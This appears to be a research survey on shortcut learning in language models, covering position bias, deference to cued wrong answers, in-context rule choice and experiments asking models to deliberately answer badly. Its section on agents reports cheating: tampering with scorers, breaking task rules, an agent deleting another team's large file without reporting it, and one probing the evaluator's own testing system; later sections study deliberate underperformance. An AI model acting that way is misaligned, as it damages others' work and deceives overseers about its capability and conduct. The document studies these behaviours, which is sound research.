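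*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) tested models from 1.7 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters in five languages. Position bias was pronounced in models with fewer than 32 billion parameters and in languages other than English. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4 had much less, and models that reason at length before answering, such as DeepSeek-V3.2 in thinking mode, had almost none. If a small model instructed to fail chooses a few letters most of the time, an experimenter therefore needs to know how often it chooses each letter without that instruction.

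The bias also occurs in reward models, which score a language model's answers during reinforcement learning. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found it in every reward model tested, including very strong ones. Most did better when the correct option came first than when it came last, but one based on DeBERTa, an older kind of language model, strongly favoured the last option.

Models also favour certain letters for the correct answer when they write multiple-choice questions. In *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026), LLaMA models tended to put the correct answer under A, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models under B, and Gemini models under B or C. Almost all of them used D too rarely. When the options had no letters, the models put the correct answer first even more often, so the letters partly counteracted the preference for the first position rather than causing it.

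A model can also do well without using the question. Test writers may make the correct option longer or more carefully qualified than the others, or write the wrong options as variations on the right one. An auditor can check for this by deleting the question and leaving only the options. A score well above chance must come from the wording of the options or from memory of the test. Reordering the options would not reveal this kind of answering, because it does not favour any letter.

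### An expert's wrong answer

Some cues are claims about the answer itself. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, Ravikiran and Vohra (2026) added a sentence to multiple-choice questions saying that a subject expert, most people, another AI assistant or a student had picked a particular wrong option, which was the same for every source. They tested four models, in the versions available in May 2026, on 5,000 questions in English and four Indian languages, with extended reasoning switched off where possible.

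A model that picks the named option may just have got the question wrong by itself. The audit therefore counts only questions that the model answered correctly without the added sentence:

switching rate = (right without the cue, then chose the named wrong option) / (right without the cue, then gave any valid answer)

| Model | Expert | Most people | Another AI | Student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 17.0% | 9.1% | 7.0% | 7.4% |
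| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.0% | 12.9% | 1.3% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 37.0% | 20.4% | 18.1% | 34.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 66.0% | 9.1% | 11.1% | 14.5% |

Across all models, the rate was 41.1% for the expert sentence and 12.5% for the majority sentence. This comparison is the most reliable because the two English sentences are closely matched, although only the majority sentence adds that the people had seen the question. The student sentence says "guessed" where the others say "chose", which may account for part of its effect. The small rates are uncertain because Ravikiran and Vohra do not report how often an irrelevant sentence would have moved a model to the same wrong option. However, an irrelevant sentence left overall accuracy at about 50%, while the expert's wrong answer reduced it to 30%.

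Accuracy rose to 84.9% when the expert's answer was correct, so following an expert is not always a mistake. Apart from the question itself, nothing in the prompt indicated whether the expert was right. Another test varied the stated reliability of the source. Gemma switched its answer in 1.3% of cases when the source was said to be right 20% of the time, and in 58.6% when it was said to be right 90% of the time. Qwen switched in 27.3% and 25.9% of cases, respectively. Qwen got 43% of the questions right without help, so following a source that is right 20% of the time would lower its accuracy on average. Gemma's answers thus depended on the source's stated reliability, while Qwen's seem to have depended mainly on whether an option was mentioned.

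In *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied small Qwen models that write out their reasoning. They gave the models the correct answer as a hint, presented as a Stanford professor's opinion, and counted a response as shortcut reasoning if the model was right with the hint and wrong without it. This misses cases where the model copied the hint but could have solved the problem without it. In the cases it did catch, the model tended to commit to its answer early and then write a plausible derivation. GPT-4o could not reliably identify these cases from the written reasoning. A measure of how early the model became sure of its answer did somewhat better, scoring 0.78 on mathematics and 0.64 on code, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

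The same team also produced a shortcut by using reinforcement learning to train a model on mathematics problems in which each question's number was also its answer. The model came to earn more reward than a copy trained on ordinary problems, but it failed when the number was missing or misleading. The professor's hint worked without any such training. An audit that only removes a cue gives the same result in both cases, so it cannot distinguish a rule that training tied to one cue from a general tendency to use whatever the prompt offers.

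### Agents that cheat

This ambiguity is greater for agents, language models that use tools such as a web browser or a command line to carry out multi-step tasks. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, which includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The cheating rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheats, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table gives some of the results, partly from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

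| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The ranking of models with similar rates is uncertain. For example, the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Cheating here includes tampering with the program that scores the task, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one run that Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

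This behavior is a shortcut in the strict sense only if the agent learned it in training. The agent in the example may never have encountered such a store in training, and may have worked out during the task that deleting the largest file was the quickest way to free up space. The cheating rate measures only what the agent did in the test, which could result from either a learned habit or a plan made during the task.

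Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has evidence that some agents consider the intended route and reject it. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports tests in which models had to find a hidden string of characters by hacking into a simulated system, within set rules. Every model tried to break the rules in some runs. In some cases, the model's written reasoning discussed whether an action would be cheating before the model went ahead, but often the models wrote nothing about the action. The location rule in the star-and-moon network involved no such deliberation, because that network had no representation of a forbidden alternative to weigh.

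Learned habits may still play a part. Training with a weak verifier taught a small model to list trains by name instead of finding the rule, and developers train agents with similar methods. AISI found no clear relation between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat, and thinks the details of training matter a good deal. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could close the loophole. An agent that keeps trying the same trick after it stops working is probably following a learned rule, while one that switches to the proper method probably chose the trick because it was available.

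Cheating can be difficult. AISI once set a task that was impossible because of a configuration error. The model wrote code and ran it on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own testing system. This plan was complicated, and it was the easier option only because the task had no intended solution that worked.

### Reliance and its cause

When an auditor changes one cue and the answer changes, the model relies on that cue, at least for prompts like those in the test. The test doesn't show why training made the model rely on it. The cue may have been simple, common in the training data, a good guide to the right answer, or something that developers rewarded. Deference to experts could have any of these origins. It could be a good guide to the right answer, for example, because claims that texts attribute to experts are often true.

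A preference for short rules might explain why a model has a favourite letter, but not why LLaMA models favour A and Qwen3 models favour B when they write questions, because the rules "always A" and "always B" have practically the same description length. Something in the models' data or training must account for the difference.

To show that a model relies on a cue because the cue is simple, a researcher would need to know how easily the model could extract each cue before it learned to rely on one, and how well each cue predicted the right answer in the training data. Hermann and Lampinen knew both for the colours and shapes they studied, because they could examine the untrained network and had made the images. Outside researchers don't know either for GPT-4o or Claude. They could come closer with OLMo-2, whose developers have published its training data and saved versions from different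 stages of training.

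## Experiments on how models choose a rule within a prompt

A model can often learn a task from a few labelled examples in its prompt, which is called in-context learning. The researcher writes the examples and so knows exactly which rules fit them, unlike an outsider auditing a finished model. Such prompts can therefore show whether a trained model prefers the simpler of two rules even when no optimiser is updating its weights.

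### Markov chains in a prompt

Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025) tested this in *In-Context Occam's Razor* by training small transformers on random sequences of symbols. Each sequence came from a Markov chain, where the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on a fixed number of symbols before it, such as the last one in an order-1 chain or the last three in an order-3 chain. The team used these two kinds equally often and generated a new chain for every sequence, so the transformer could predict well only by estimating the chain's probabilities from the sequence itself.

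Every order-1 chain is also an order-3 chain in which the two earlier symbols make no difference, so a sequence from an order-1 chain fits both classes. To see which class the transformer was using, the team compared its predictions with counts of how often each symbol had followed the latest symbol in the prompt, and with counts of how often it had followed the latest three symbols. These counts differ even on an order-1 sequence, because the second set divides the same data among many more combinations and is noisier.

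The transformer's predictions matched the order-1 counts on order-1 sequences and the order-3 counts on order-3 sequences. It thus used the simple rule when that rule was sufficient and the complex rule when the context required it.

### What extra parameters cost

Deora and colleagues explain this with Bayesian statistics. An ideal predictor that has seen both kinds of chain asks how probable each class makes the whole sequence, averaged over all the chains in the class. For a long sequence of T symbols, the answer in bits is approximately

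log₂ P(sequence | class) ≈ fit − (k/2)·log₂ T

Here "fit" is the log-probability of the sequence under the best-fitting chain in the class, and k is the number of probabilities to estimate. The second term is a complexity penalty. It arises because a larger class contains chains that fit many more possible sequences, so each sequence gets a smaller share of the probability.

Suppose there are only two symbols, 0 and 1. An order-1 chain has 2 free parameters, the probability of a 1 after a 0 and after a 1. An order-3 chain has 8, one for each combination of three symbols. With 256 symbols in the prompt, log₂ T is 8, so the penalty is 8 bits for order 1 and 32 bits for order 3. If both classes fit about equally well, the simpler one gains

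(6/2)·log₂ 256 = 24 bits

A predictor that started with even odds would then favour the order-1 class by about 17 million to one.

The complex class wins if it improves the fit by more than 24 bits, or about 0.09 bits per symbol. If using the last three symbols to predict the next one saves 0.3 bits per symbol, the order-3 class gains 77 bits in fit and wins by about 53. Longer prompts favor the complex class because the gain in fit grows in proportion to T, while the penalty grows only with the logarithm of T.

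This is the same trade-off as in the description-length theory of training, with the prompt in place of the training set. *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* (2024) shows that the usual next-token loss is equivalent to a data compression method. Minimising this loss during training reduces both the errors and the complexity of the rule that a model infers from its context.

### A preference that depends on training

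The Bayesian explanation assumes that training has already taught the transformer to predict as well as possible on its mixture of sequences. When Deora and colleagues instead trained transformers only on order-3 chains, the models still used order-3 counts on order-1 sequences. The first transformers had therefore learned to prefer the simpler class from training on both classes, and the architecture alone did not produce that preference.

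A version with linear regression gave the same two results. Each example in a prompt was a list of numbers, called features, and a target value equal to a weighted sum of them. The target depended on all the features in the complex class and on only the first half in the simple class. With 20 features and 15 examples from the simple class, many weightings of all 20 features fit the examples perfectly, and so does one weighting of just the first 10. A transformer trained on both classes gave predictions closer to the 10-feature solution, while one trained only on the complex class followed the standard solution for all 20 features.

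Deora and colleagues also tested GPT-4, whose training they did not control. The examples in each prompt were strings of five to seven bits, each labeled 0 or 1. The simple rule was to copy the first bit, and the complex rule was to take the majority of three bits, such as the second, fourth and fifth. In one kind of prompt, both rules gave the right label for every example but different labels for the final string, which GPT-4 had to label itself. Across 50 prompts, GPT-4 mostly answered with the first bit.

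In the other kind of prompt, the first bit gave the wrong label for every example, and GPT-4's answers agreed more with the majority rule. This resembles the switch in the Markov experiment, but GPT-4 may instead have learned to reverse the first bit, without ever computing a majority. Both rules give the same answers here, because reversing a bit that is always wrong gives the right label in the examples and in the final question. The Markov experiment does not have this problem, because reversing the order-1 counts cannot produce order-3 predictions. The first half of the GPT-4 test also has another possible explanation, since the first bit may stand out because of its position rather than because copying it is simple.

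Evidence from a different task counts against a general preference for simple explanations. In *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, Sun and Saparov (2025) gave models descriptions of fictional worlds with some facts missing and asked for hypotheses that would explain a set of observations. For an example with real animals, suppose the prompt says that rats and squirrels are rodents and that several individual rats and squirrels are mammals. Separate rules for rats and squirrels would explain these observations, but the single rule "all rodents are mammals" explains them more simply.

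When one fact was missing from the smallest worlds, all the models found the simplest hypothesis more than 80% of the time. In larger worlds with several missing facts, they often explained the observations without finding the simplest set of hypotheses. GPT-5.4 and o3 did better than an older Llama model, but they still explained the observations more often than they found the simplest set. A common error was to repeat an observation as its own explanation. Copying a sentence from the prompt is easy but produces a longer list of hypotheses, so the easiest answer to produce need not be the simplest rule.

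### Shortcuts in worked examples

Earlier experiments planted shortcuts in prompts written in ordinary language. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, showed models four labelled texts, such as film reviews marked positive or negative. They added a trigger, either a common word or the sentence "This is a shortcut", to the examples with one of the labels. A model could then label new texts by their meaning or by the trigger. They tested the models on texts that contained the trigger but belonged under the other label.

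The table averages the results for four sizes of OPT, an open model family, over four datasets.

| Model | Normal accuracy | Points lost, trigger word | Points lost, trigger sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 84% | 9 | 30 |
| OPT-2.7B | 83% | 5 | 31 |
| OPT-6.7B | 87% | 9 | 30 |
| OPT-13B | 90% | 19 | 33 |

Adding the trigger to the examples alone, or to the test texts alone, changed accuracy by only a few points, so the losses came from the link between the trigger and the label. In a variant with eight examples, putting the trigger in one example lowered accuracy more than putting it in four. Tang and colleagues conclude that larger models rely more on shortcuts. The trigger word results support this for the largest model, but the trigger sentence had nearly the same effect at every size, and on one dataset it lowered accuracy least in the largest OPT model.

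The answers in the examples can also form a pattern. According to the survey *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), models lean towards A when A is the answer to more of the examples, even if B is correct for the new question. If every example has the answer A, the rules "choose the correct option" and "choose A" fit the examples equally well.

However, models sometimes follow a deeper feature when a shallow cue fits the examples equally well. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (Si, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) gave two GPT-3 models 16 examples whose labels could be predicted equally well from either of two features. In one test, the positive reviews all ended with one punctuation mark and the negative ones with another. The labels were 1 and 0, so they did not show which feature to use. Both models generally labeled reviews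 by sentiment rather than punctuation, although checking the last character is a far shorter rule.

On tasks with pairs of sentences, the base model tended to follow shallow features such as shared words, while the instruction-tuned model followed the meaning. Both models saw the same examples, so the difference must come from their earlier training. Instructions did not always override these preferences. The instruction-tuned model kept following sentiment when instructed to use punctuation, even when Si and colleagues added examples that fit only the punctuation rule.

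### Three explanations of failure

A model that ignores part of a prompt may be following a simpler rule, may be unable to do what the prompt asks, or may have a strong prior, meaning that its training made one kind of answer much more likely before it read the prompt. Deora and colleagues trained transformers that show these causes are separate. Training only on order-3 chains gave one transformer a prior for the complex class, so it used that class even when the simple class was sufficient. Another, with very small internal vectors, learned to use order-1 counts but lacked the capacity to learn order-3 counts.

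The explanations predict different results when an experimenter changes the task:

| Change | Preference for a simple rule | Strong prior | Inability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the habitual rule the more complex one | The model drops the habit | The model keeps the habit | No clear prediction |
| Replace familiar labels with meaningless ones | Little change | The failure disappears | The failure remains |
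| Sample many answers to the same request | Some may comply | Some may comply | Almost none comply |

Si and colleagues' punctuation test is an example of the first change, and its result fits a strong prior. The test separates a prior from a preference for short rules, but not from a preference for whatever the trained model can extract most easily, because sentiment may have been the easier feature for models already trained on a great deal of text.

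### Flipped labels

The second change comes from experiments with reversed labels. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) gave models examples in which, for instance, every positive review was labeled "negative". They scored the answers against the true labels, so a model that followed the examples perfectly would score close to 0%, and one that ignored them would keep its normal score.

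Small models' answers changed little when the labels in the examples were reversed. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with normal labels to 22.5% with all labels reversed, so it mostly followed the examples. Google's PaLM models fell as low as 31%. If larger models simply relied more on what they had learned in training, their answers should have changed less than those of small models.

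The team then replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar". Neither word is normally associated with sentiment, so a model can learn which one to use only from the examples. Small models lost much more accuracy than large ones, which lost little. Small models therefore failed with reversed labels partly because they could not learn a new mapping from the examples.

Flan-PaLM, an instruction-tuned version of PaLM, failed to follow reversed labels at any size, and its accuracy never fell below chance. Yet it was better than PaLM at learning arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar", by 9.6 percentage points for the 8-billion-parameter version. This suggests that the model can learn a mapping from the prompt, but that the familiar meanings of the words interfere when the labels are reversed. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) supports this reading. Further training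 on tasks with arbitrary symbols as labels restored much of the ability to follow reversed labels, although that training included no reversed labels.

*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that small models followed reversed labels in 51.6% of cases on one set of film reviews and 52.6% on another. With only two labels, scores this close to 50% are hard to interpret. The examples and the prior may have cancelled each other out, or the models may have been guessing.

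The Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse, drew attention to related failures. In its distractor tasks, the prompt contains an easier task that a model might do instead of the requested one. These tasks and the work on reversed labels show that the effect of model size depends on the kind of conflict in the prompt.

### Requests that go against training

*Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of instructions that conflict with how instruction-tuned models usually respond. It has 506 questions in English and 506 in Chinese, divided into eight types. Other language models grade the answers, and they agreed with human experts on 98% of a set of test cases. The table shows English scores in per cent for o3 at high effort and for two versions of Qwen3-235B, one of which writes out its thinking before it answers.

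| Type | Example | o3 | Qwen3, thinking | Qwen3, no thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question correction | A sum whose correct answer is not among the options | 57 | 6 | 35 |
| Intentional textual flaws | Write three sentences with one, two and three typos | 88 | 57 | 36 |
| Code without comments | Write a database command with no comments | 83 | 80 | 85 |
| Unusual formatting | Give ten pieces of advice without a list or paragraph breaks | 68 | 58 | 22 |
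| Deliberately incorrect answers | Answer ten easy questions but get only five right | 79 | 58 | 22 |
| Instructional induction | Two people run a 400-metre path at different speeds. How far does each run? | 71 | 40 | 47 |
| Mid-turn modification | A prompt cancels its own earlier requests | 85 | 65 | 59 |
| Counterfactual answering | Answer only from a passage that contains a false statement | 82 | 69 | 52 |
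| All questions | | 76 | 54 | 40 |

The highest overall scores in English were 76% for o3, 75% for o3-mini and 74% for GPT-5. GPT-4.1 scored 50% and DeepSeek-V3.1 34%. These are no longer the leading models, but the pattern across types is informative.

Thinking raised the overall score and helped most with unusual formats and deliberate errors. But the thinking version of Qwen3 did much worse on questions with no correct option. One of the benchmark's examples from another model, Claude Opus 4, suggests why. In its written reasoning, Claude calculated that an empty cup weighed 75 grams, noticed that this was not an option, and chose 45 grams as "a reasonable middle value". It had solved the problem but still followed the convention that one of the options in a multiple-choice question is correct.

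The two Qwen3 versions differ in their training as well as in whether they think first, so thinking alone cannot explain the full difference between them in the table. ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6 gives a cleaner comparison because the same model can run with thinking on or off. It also did best with thinking on, although in Chinese its automatic mode, in which the model decides when to think, did worse than no thinking.

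Two results suggest that inability causes only some of the failures. When Zhang, Lei and colleagues sampled 32 answers to each question and kept the best, four of the five models they tried scored about 90% or more. This test is generous, because a model that complies only 7% of the time would produce at least one good answer in 32 about 90% of the time, but it still shows that the models were able to do most of what was asked. Also, when asked for deliberately incorrect answers, Qwen3's thinking version scored 58% in English and 95% on the same questions in Chinese. It can presumably work out what the task involves, and something about the English prompts or its English training made it comply less often.

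*Inverse IFEval* attributes the failures to "cognitive inertia", its name for habits from training. The benchmark doesn't test this directly, because it doesn't measure each model's habits. Its task types also have different requirements. Question correction prompts don't tell the model to point out the error, so a model that picks the nearest option may be doing what it thinks the user wants. The question about the runners doesn't require an unusual answer, and a model that starts calculating with the speeds may be matching the question to a familiar kind of problem.

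### Measuring the habit first

In *ReFormBench*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) measured ten models' formatting habits by first recording how each model formatted its answer to a question when the prompt did not specify a format. For example, a ban on bullet points counted as going against a model's habit only if the model had used them in that answer. They wrote instructions with three formatting requirements each, discarded the instructions that models followed most reliably, and kept 5,000.

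In a test of Qwen3.6-27B, the model's habit made only a small difference. When each requirement appeared in a separate prompt, the model met 86.8% of those that went against its habit and 91.3% of those that agreed with it. When all three appeared together, the figures fell to 84.1% and 87.3%. Because both figures fell, conflict with habit can't be the only cause of failure. The comparison is imperfect because the two groups contain different requirements and a single answer may not represent a model's usual format. Still, the gap of three to five points is much smaller than the failures with reversed labels in 2023.

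Some of the remaining failures were also avoidable. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B met all three requirements in 53% of prompts, and in 65% when it was advised to identify every requirement, plan the format and check the answer.

### Asking for a wrong answer

Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, controlled for whether a model knew the answer at all. They gave Qwen3.5 models the same question with a normal instruction and with a conflicting one, such as to choose an incorrect option or to report the opposite sentiment. Like the switching rate in Ravikiran and Vohra's audit, their failure rate counts only questions that a model answered correctly under the normal instruction:

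failure rate = (correct under both instructions) / (correct under the normal instruction)

The models answered without writing any reasoning, and each figure averages three wordings of the instruction.

| Model size | Normal accuracy, science questions | Failure rate, science | Failure rate, reading | Failure rate, financial sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 65% | 80% | 96% | 98% |
| 2B | 80% | 92% | 98% | 94% |
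| 4B | 92% | 36% | 81% | 33% |
| 9B | 95% | 20% | 25% | 57% |
| 27B | 98% | 0.5% | 4% | 2% |

When the prompt asked for a wrong answer, the smallest models nearly always gave the correct one anyway, while the largest almost never did. The results for mid-sized models depended heavily on the prompt's wording. For the 9-billion-parameter model, the failure rate on financial sentiment had a standard deviation of 47 percentage points across the three wordings.

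Farajidizaji and Raina say that their measure does not explain why the models fail. The small models could answer the questions, but they may have been unable to reverse an answer in a single step or may have had a strong prior for correct answers. In a third task, which asked for twice the answer to an arithmetic problem, the failure rate is less useful because any wrong number counts as a success.

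The multiple-choice results can be compared with the simplest way of complying, which is to choose the same letter whatever the question. The science and reading questions had four options, so this strategy would hit the correct one about 25% of the time if the correct answers were evenly spread across the letters. The two smallest models chose the correct option 80% to 98% of the time, so they were still answering the question. The largest, at 0.5% and 4%, must have used the content to avoid the correct option so reliably. Its rates varied little between the wordings, only one of which told it to identify the correct option first. Only the 9-billion-parameter model had rates close to 25%, which could come from choosing a fixed letter or from following the instruction on some questions and ignoring it on others. Telling these apart would require knowing which letters it chose.

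## Experiments that tell models to answer badly

Farajidizaji and Raina recorded whether a model obeyed a request for a wrong answer, but not which letters it chose. Cacioli recorded both in three studies from April 2026, and registered the hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data. The studies directly test the prediction that a model told to answer badly will comply in the simplest way it can. All three used the same 2,000 ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro, 500 each in physics, law, psychology and economics. The models were small, with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters, and answered with a single letter, almost always under greedy decoding.

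### Why a score below chance is informative

The pilot study used an idea from tests that psychologists use to detect faked impairment. On questions with two options, someone who doesn't know the answers will guess and get about half of them right. On 100 such questions, guessing produces 35 or fewer correct answers less than 0.2% of the time, so a score that low is strong evidence that the person recognised many of the correct answers and avoided them. Cacioli notes that such scores are rare even among people who fake, so a score at chance does not rule out faking.

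With ten options, chance is 10%, so scores have less room to fall below it. A language model might also score below chance without avoiding correct answers, for instance by favouring a letter that is rarely correct.

### The pilot

Cacioli tested Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3.5-mini in each of the four subjects, for 12 combinations of model and subject. The main instruction was to "deliberately underperform". The registered criterion was that at least 3 of the 12 combinations would score significantly below 10%. None did, and the lowest score was 15.6%, for Llama-3-8B in law.

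Cacioli calculates that the test would reliably detect a score of 6% or less. A model that always avoids its best answer and picks at random from the other nine would score about 8% in physics and law, where these models normally get 26% to 34% right. The test could have missed such a model there. In psychology and economics the model would score 4% to 6%, so the test could have detected it in six of the 12 combinations. The actual scores were much higher.

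The pilot also tried other instructions. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the four subjects.

| Instruction | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | Phi-3.5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer normally | 45 | 40 | 42 |
| Warning of a high-stakes test | 46 | 40 | 41 |
| Deliberately underperform | 43 | 26 | 39 |
| Answer as a struggling student | 44 | 39 | 44 |
| Disagree with the consensus answer | 38 | 16 | 34 |
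| Pick the option least likely to be correct | 6 | 21 | 5 |

When told to underperform, Qwen and Phi mostly answered as they did under the normal instruction, giving the same letter on 61% to 89% of questions, depending on the subject. When the prompt asked for the least likely option, their scores fell to about the level expected from perfect avoidance of the correct answer. They could therefore use a question's content to answer it wrongly, so inability doesn't explain why they mostly didn't do so when told to underperform.

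Some of the scores are less clearly below chance than the averages suggest. Each model answered only about 167 questions per subject under this instruction. Cacioli says the below-chance scores would survive a correction for multiple tests, but by a binomial calculation only the four between 2.4% and 3.0% do, out of eight. Two scores of 5.4% are below chance but would not pass the corrected threshold. The law scores, 12.0% for Qwen and 8.4% for Phi, are not clearly below chance.

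Llama, by contrast, changed most of its answers when told to underperform, but it stayed above chance even when told to pick the least likely option. On psychology questions, it chose the correct option 34% of the time under that instruction.

### Measuring a preference for certain letters

When told to underperform, Llama chose E for 31.8% of its answers and F for 26.1%. Cacioli summarises this concentration with response-position entropy. If p_A to p_J are the shares of answers on the ten letters, then

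entropy = −(p_A·log p_A + ... + p_J·log p_J) / log 10

The result is 1 if the model uses all ten letters equally often and 0 if it uses only one. If half the answers are one letter and the other half are spread evenly over the remaining nine, the entropy is 0.78. Llama's entropy was 0.977 under the normal instruction and 0.793 under the instruction to underperform. The normal instruction is needed as a baseline because small models often favour some letters anyway.

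Low entropy does not prove that a model ignored the content. A model could work out the correct option and then answer E, except when E is correct, when it answers F. If the correct answers were evenly spread across the options, its entropy would be only 0.14, even though every answer depends on the content. To distinguish this model from one that ignores the content, an experimenter has to check how often it chooses its most frequent letter when that letter is correct.

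On physics questions where the correct answer was E, Llama's accuracy was 32.7 percentage points higher under the instruction to underperform than under the normal one, so it did not avoid E when E was correct. Where the correct answer was A, accuracy was 22.7 points lower.

### Rotating the options

MMLU-Pro lists its options in a fixed order, so the options under E and F may have tended to look like plausible mistakes. The second study tested this by rotating the ten options of each question by a random number of places. With a rotation of three places, for example, the text under B moved to E. A model that prefers certain letters should keep choosing those letters after the rotation, while one that chooses by content should choose the same text under its new letter.

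Across all the questions together, Llama-3-8B kept its letters:

| Letter | Share of answers, original order | Share of answers, rotated |
|---|---|---|
| E | 51.2% | 49.9% |
| F | 17.2% | 17.5% |
| G | 12.1% | 12.8% |

Moving only 2.5% of the answers to a different letter would make the two distributions identical. For the normal instruction and the instruction to underperform, the figure was 48.1%. Qwen and Phi again hardly complied, and their answers stayed evenly spread across the letters.

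The registered test looked at individual questions and was inconclusive. Cacioli's two main conditions for saying that the model tracked position were that it repeat its letter on more than 50% of questions and that this rate exceed the rate of following the text by at least 30 percentage points. Llama repeated its letter on 37.3% of questions, followed the text on 19.7% and did neither on 43.0%. A further check, in which the model answered each question five times with random sampling, was also inconclusive, although E and F remained the most common letters.

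Cacioli concludes that the threshold was badly chosen, because changing the options changes the model's computation and can shift it from E to F. That is plausible, but the item-level numbers are also evidence that the content mattered. If Llama had drawn each letter at random from the distribution in the table, regardless of the question, it would have repeated its letter on about 31% of questions, close to the observed rate, but followed the text on only about 8%. It actually followed the text two and a half times as often as that.

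The accuracy scores support the same conclusion. After the rotation, Llama chose E for 49.9% of all questions but for 72.1% of those where E was correct. It was also about twice as likely to choose F when F was correct as it was overall. A model that ignored the content would have chosen each letter equally often whether or not that letter was correct, and a model that avoided correct answers would have chosen each letter less often when it was correct. Llama seems to have combined a strong preference for a few letters with some ordinary attempts to answer correctly.

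### Six instructions, from vague to specific

The third study tested the prediction most directly. Cacioli gave Llama-3-8B and its successor, Llama-3.1-8B, six adversarial instructions that varied in specificity. The two-step instruction told the model to identify the answer most likely to be correct and then choose a different one. Each table cell lists the figure for Llama-3-8B first, then the one for Llama-3.1-8B. The last column shows the correlation between a question's difficulty and whether the model got it right.

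| Instruction | Accuracy | Entropy | Most common letter | Difficulty correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 38.4% / 40.8% | 0.971 / 0.983 | B 14.4% / C 15.1% | |
| Vague adversarial request | 29.9% / 32.6% | 0.922 / 0.921 | G 23.2% / G 25.0% | −0.569 / −0.579 |
| Underperform | 21.7% / 22.3% | 0.696 / 0.597 | E 49.6% / G 64.3% | −0.371 / −0.363 |
| Imitate lower ability | 14.2% / 18.5% | 0.530 / 0.502 | E 53.3% / G 72.1% | −0.180 / −0.289 |
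| Direct inversion | 13.5% / 18.2% | 0.859 / 0.836 | G 32.7% / G 28.7% | −0.116 / −0.273 |
| Two-step avoidance | 9.9% / 12.8% | 0.006 / 0.202 | I 99.9% / I 87.4% | +0.069 / −0.007 |
| Least likely option | 16.9% / 18.4% | 0.803 / 0.621 | I 35.5% / J 57.4% | −0.168 / −0.219 |

Cacioli had expected content-blind answers to the vague request and the request to underperform, and content-aware answers to the two-step and least-likely instructions. But the two-step instruction produced by far the strongest collapse onto a single option. Llama-3-8B chose option I for nearly every question, including those where I was correct.

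### What the difficulty correlation measures

Cacioli treats a clearly negative difficulty correlation as a sign that the model engaged with the content, because it did better on easy questions than on hard ones. But a model that works out the correct answer in order to avoid it should do worst on the easy questions, where it knows what to avoid, so its correlation should be positive.

The study defines a question's difficulty as one minus the share of correct answers the model gave to it under the normal instruction. It reports 29,600 trials, exactly the number expected if two models each answered 2,000 questions once under seven instructions and 200 questions once under four control prompts. With only one answer per question under the normal instruction, difficulty can only be 0 or 1, depending on whether the model got that question right.

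For a model with Llama-3-8B's normal accuracy, the correlation is then −1 if the model ignores the instruction and answers as usual, about 0 if it answers without regard to content, and about +0.21 if it always avoids its best answer and picks at random from the rest. By Cacioli's criterion, the model that ignores the instruction would count as the most content-engaged.

We can also use the reported accuracies and correlations to calculate how often each model was right on the questions it normally gets right and on those it normally gets wrong. The first rate is the same as Farajidizaji and Raina's failure rate.

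| Instruction | Still right, if normally right | Right, if normally wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Vague adversarial request | 63% / 65% | 9% / 10% |
| Underperform | 41% / 40% | 10% / 10% |
| Imitate lower ability | 22% / 32% | 9% / 9% |
| Direct inversion | 19% / 31% | 10% / 9% |
| Two-step avoidance | 7% / 13% | 12% / 13% |
| Least likely option | 25% / 29% | 12% / 11% |
| Perfect avoider | 0% | 11% |

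On questions that the models normally get wrong, they scored close to chance whatever the instruction. Nearly all the differences between instructions are on questions that the models normally get right, where every rate is well above 10% except under the two-step instruction. The negative correlations therefore come from questions that the models kept answering correctly. Llama-3-8B's results under the instruction to underperform are roughly what we would expect if it answered a third of the questions normally and chose letters without regard to content for the rest. It would then score 40% on the questions it normally gets right, close to the observed 41%.

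Averages like these cannot rule out that a model avoided the correct answer on some questions and answered others honestly. But none of the six instructions produced a score that only avoidance could explain.

The small positive correlation for the two-step instruction doesn't require avoidance either. Llama-3-8B's accuracy normally falls by about 2.8 points for each position further down the list the correct option appears. By that trend, it should get about 29% right when the answer is I, compared with 38% overall. A model that always answers I is right on exactly those harder questions, which gives a correlation of about +0.07.

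### How the prediction fared

The vague request should have been the easiest to satisfy with a single letter, but both models spread their answers fairly evenly across the letters and still correctly answered nearly two thirds of the questions they normally get right. Cacioli describes this as preserved content engagement, contrary to the registered hypothesis. Since that engagement consists largely of honest answers, "partial compliance" is a more accurate description.

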